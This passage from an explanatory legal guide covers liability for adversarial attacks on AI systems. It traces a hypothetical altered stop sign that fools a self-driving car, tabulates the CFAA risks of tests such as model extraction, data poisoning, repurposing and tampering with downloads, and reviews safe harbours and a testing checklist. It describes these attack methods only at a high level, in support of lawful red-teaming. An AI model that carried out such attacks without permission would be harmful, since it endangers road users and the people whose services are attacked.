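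The Act makes companies answer for safety information instead. A company that the government has authorised or licensed commits an offence if it gives false safety information or withholds what it has to provide. Section 25 adds an aggravated offence, with a maximum of 14 years in prison for an individual, if:

- accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident
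- an incident of that kind then happened while the self-driving feature was on
- it killed or seriously injured someone.

The prosecution does not have to prove that disclosure would have prevented the crash, but the accused has a defence if they prove that the withheld information no longer had a significant effect on the risk by the time of the crash. Like section 22B, these provisions are due to take effect when the government implements the full Act.

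### One altered sign, traced through four parties

Suppose that the full Act is in force in 2028. Osei hires a self-driving car in Leeds and sits in the driving seat with the self-driving feature on. A man has put a computed sticker on a stop sign, and the car drives past it and seriously injures a cyclist. The maker had found this weakness six months earlier but left it out of the safety information it had to give the government. The maker had also issued a software fix, but the hire company never installed it.

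**The attacker** faces the road traffic offences, including section 22B, if prosecutors can identify him and prove that the sticker caused the failure. The cyclist can also sue him, but he may be unable to pay damages.

Osei, the occupant, is immune from prosecution for the missed sign if she can prove that the feature was on and that she had not ignored a request to take over. She would lose this protection if she had tampered with the car to make the feature work on a road where it was not authorised.

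The hire company, as **operator**, may be liable in negligence for not installing the fix if the fix would have made the car stop. The cyclist does not have to wait for that dispute to end, because under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 the car's insurer pays first and can then claim against whoever was responsible. The insurer may be able to recover the money from the hire company if the company knew the update was critical to safety.

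**The maker** could face the aggravated offence for withholding its test result. Its lawyers might dispute what counts as an incident "of that kind". If the phrase means "missing a stop sign", the prosecution's case is easy, but if it means "missing a sign with this exact pattern", the case may fail. The maker's lawyers could also argue that the fix had removed the risk. The prosecution would reply that the fix had not reached this car, and that the government might have insisted that it be installed if it had known of the danger.

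If the crash had happened in Lyon, with a car first sold in 2027, the cyclist could also claim directly against the maker under the new directive. Neither the sticker nor the hire company's failure to update the car would reduce the maker's liability to the cyclist, because the hire company and whoever placed the sticker are third parties. The maker could try to recover a share of the compensation from both under national law. It would struggle to use the fix it issued as a defence, because the weakness was already in the car when it was sold.

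A robotaxi has no user-in-charge, so a passenger is not legally its driver. A company that both builds the driving system and runs the service is maker and operator. The directive treats a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer.

### Which tests create legal risk

Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, analysed tests under the two parts of the US anti-hacking law, the CFAA, that deal with gaining information through unauthorised access and causing damage. They imagined a tester who is a legitimate user of an online image-recognition service. Its terms ban reverse engineering, disruption and derivative works. American courts then disagreed on whether breaking such terms could count as exceeding authorised access, so the analysis gives a result for each reading:

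| Test | Access, narrow reading | Access, broad reading | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitting an input that gets a wrong answer | No | No | No |
| Copying the model or inferring its training data from its answers | No | Possible | No |
| Making the model do a different task | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning the training data | No | Possible | Yes |
| Tampering with a model before others download it | Yes | Yes | Possible |
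| Exploiting an ordinary software flaw | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A tester who gets a wrong answer to their own query bypasses no barrier and changes nothing in the service. Copying the model does not damage it, but a court might call it reverse engineering. Poisoning alters the model for other users, and tampering with downloads or exploiting a software flaw can involve an ordinary computer break-in.

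The conclusion about repurposing a model for a different task is less convincing. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe an image classifier that researchers repurposed to count squares, and say this impairs the system's integrity. But repurposing leaves the model unchanged, as does an altered image that gets a wrong answer, so it is unclear why only repurposing counts as damage.

They correctly predicted that the Supreme Court would reject the broad reading, which it did in *Van Buren* in 2021. The ruling removes much of the risk in that column, but not all of it, because the Court left open whether a contract can put part of a system off limits or only a technical barrier can.

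The low rating for the first test also applies only when the wrong answer goes to the tester. Putting the same pattern on a public road could cause the error in someone else's car and endanger people. The researchers who tested production cars on a car park roof avoided this problem. Sending many queries can also create a legal risk, because overloading a small service may count as damage.

A tester who commits no crime may still face a civil claim. The CFAA lets some victims sue for their losses, and a company can sue for breach of contract or close the tester's account.

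### Good-faith policies and company safe harbours

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and who use the results mainly to improve security. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet does not qualify.

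The policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing, and the department can withdraw it without a vote in Congress. Its wording also fits some AI tests better than others. A pattern that makes a face matcher accept an impostor clearly exposes a security flaw, but a test of how often the matcher fails for different groups of people may not count as security research.

The UK's Computer Misuse Act has no specific defence for security research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities within set limits. Unless such a defence is now in force, testers in Britain should rely on the system owner's consent.

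Some companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against testers who follow published rules. For years, Tesla has promised not to treat good-faith research on a car registered for that purpose as unauthorised access. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug-bounty programmes, published standard safe-harbour terms that other companies can adopt for AI research.

Such promises usually cover only the company that makes them. A bank can permit attacks on its own account-opening page, but not on the servers of the supplier that compares the faces. Many programmes also exclude physical tests, attacks that interrupt a service, or outputs that are wrong without any software flaw. The promise does not protect a tester whose attack falls under an exclusion.

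### Whether the law should exempt researchers

Siva Kumar and colleagues make the strongest argument for a legal exemption. Restrictive terms deter researchers, who fear lawsuits, but criminals ignore them. As a result, the public learns less about weak systems without any reduction in what attackers learn. A statutory exemption would also last longer than a prosecutor's policy and could protect people who test products whose makers refuse permission.

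Opponents can reply that an attacker caught in the act could claim to be doing research. Investigators would then have to work out their intent, often before any report to the company existed. Physical tests raise a more serious objection, because the people crossing at an altered stop sign have not agreed to take part. Companies also have a fair interest in stopping strangers from running thousands of attacks on a live service.

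In December 2025, Portugal adopted a conditional exemption for researchers who seek only to find and report vulnerabilities. It excludes methods such as denial of service and phishing. These limits suit ordinary computer security but could cause problems for AI tests, because a test that makes a robotaxi stop interrupts a service, and a prompt injection sent by email may look like phishing.

There is a good case for exempting security testers from computer-crime law when they risk only their own equipment, account or data and report what they find. The case is weak for tests on live roads or other people's accounts, where testers should need permission. Any exemption should leave road traffic and fraud offences in place.

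### What a tester should have in writing

Before starting, a tester should have a signed agreement that covers:

1. **Permission** from everyone who controls part of the system, including suppliers and cloud services, with proof that each signatory has authority to give it.
2. **Scope**, including the names of the testers, the systems, dates, permitted attacks and maximum number of queries.
3. **Safety**, including a closed site, a person who can stop the test, and an emergency contact at the company. Testing on a public road also requires the road authority's consent, because a carmaker cannot authorise anyone to alter a public sign.
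4. **Faces and documents**, with consent from each volunteer, and rules on storing and deleting their images. A bank's permission may not make it lawful to possess a forged passport, so the tester needs separate legal advice before using one.
5. **Legal protection**, in which the company agrees not to sue or close accounts over permitted tests, sets aside any conflicting terms of service, and confirms to the police on request that it authorised the work.
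6. **Insurance**, stating who pays if the test injures someone or damages property.
7. **Reporting**, with a deadline for the company to respond, a date after which the tester may publish, and a right to warn the authorities sooner if lives are at risk.
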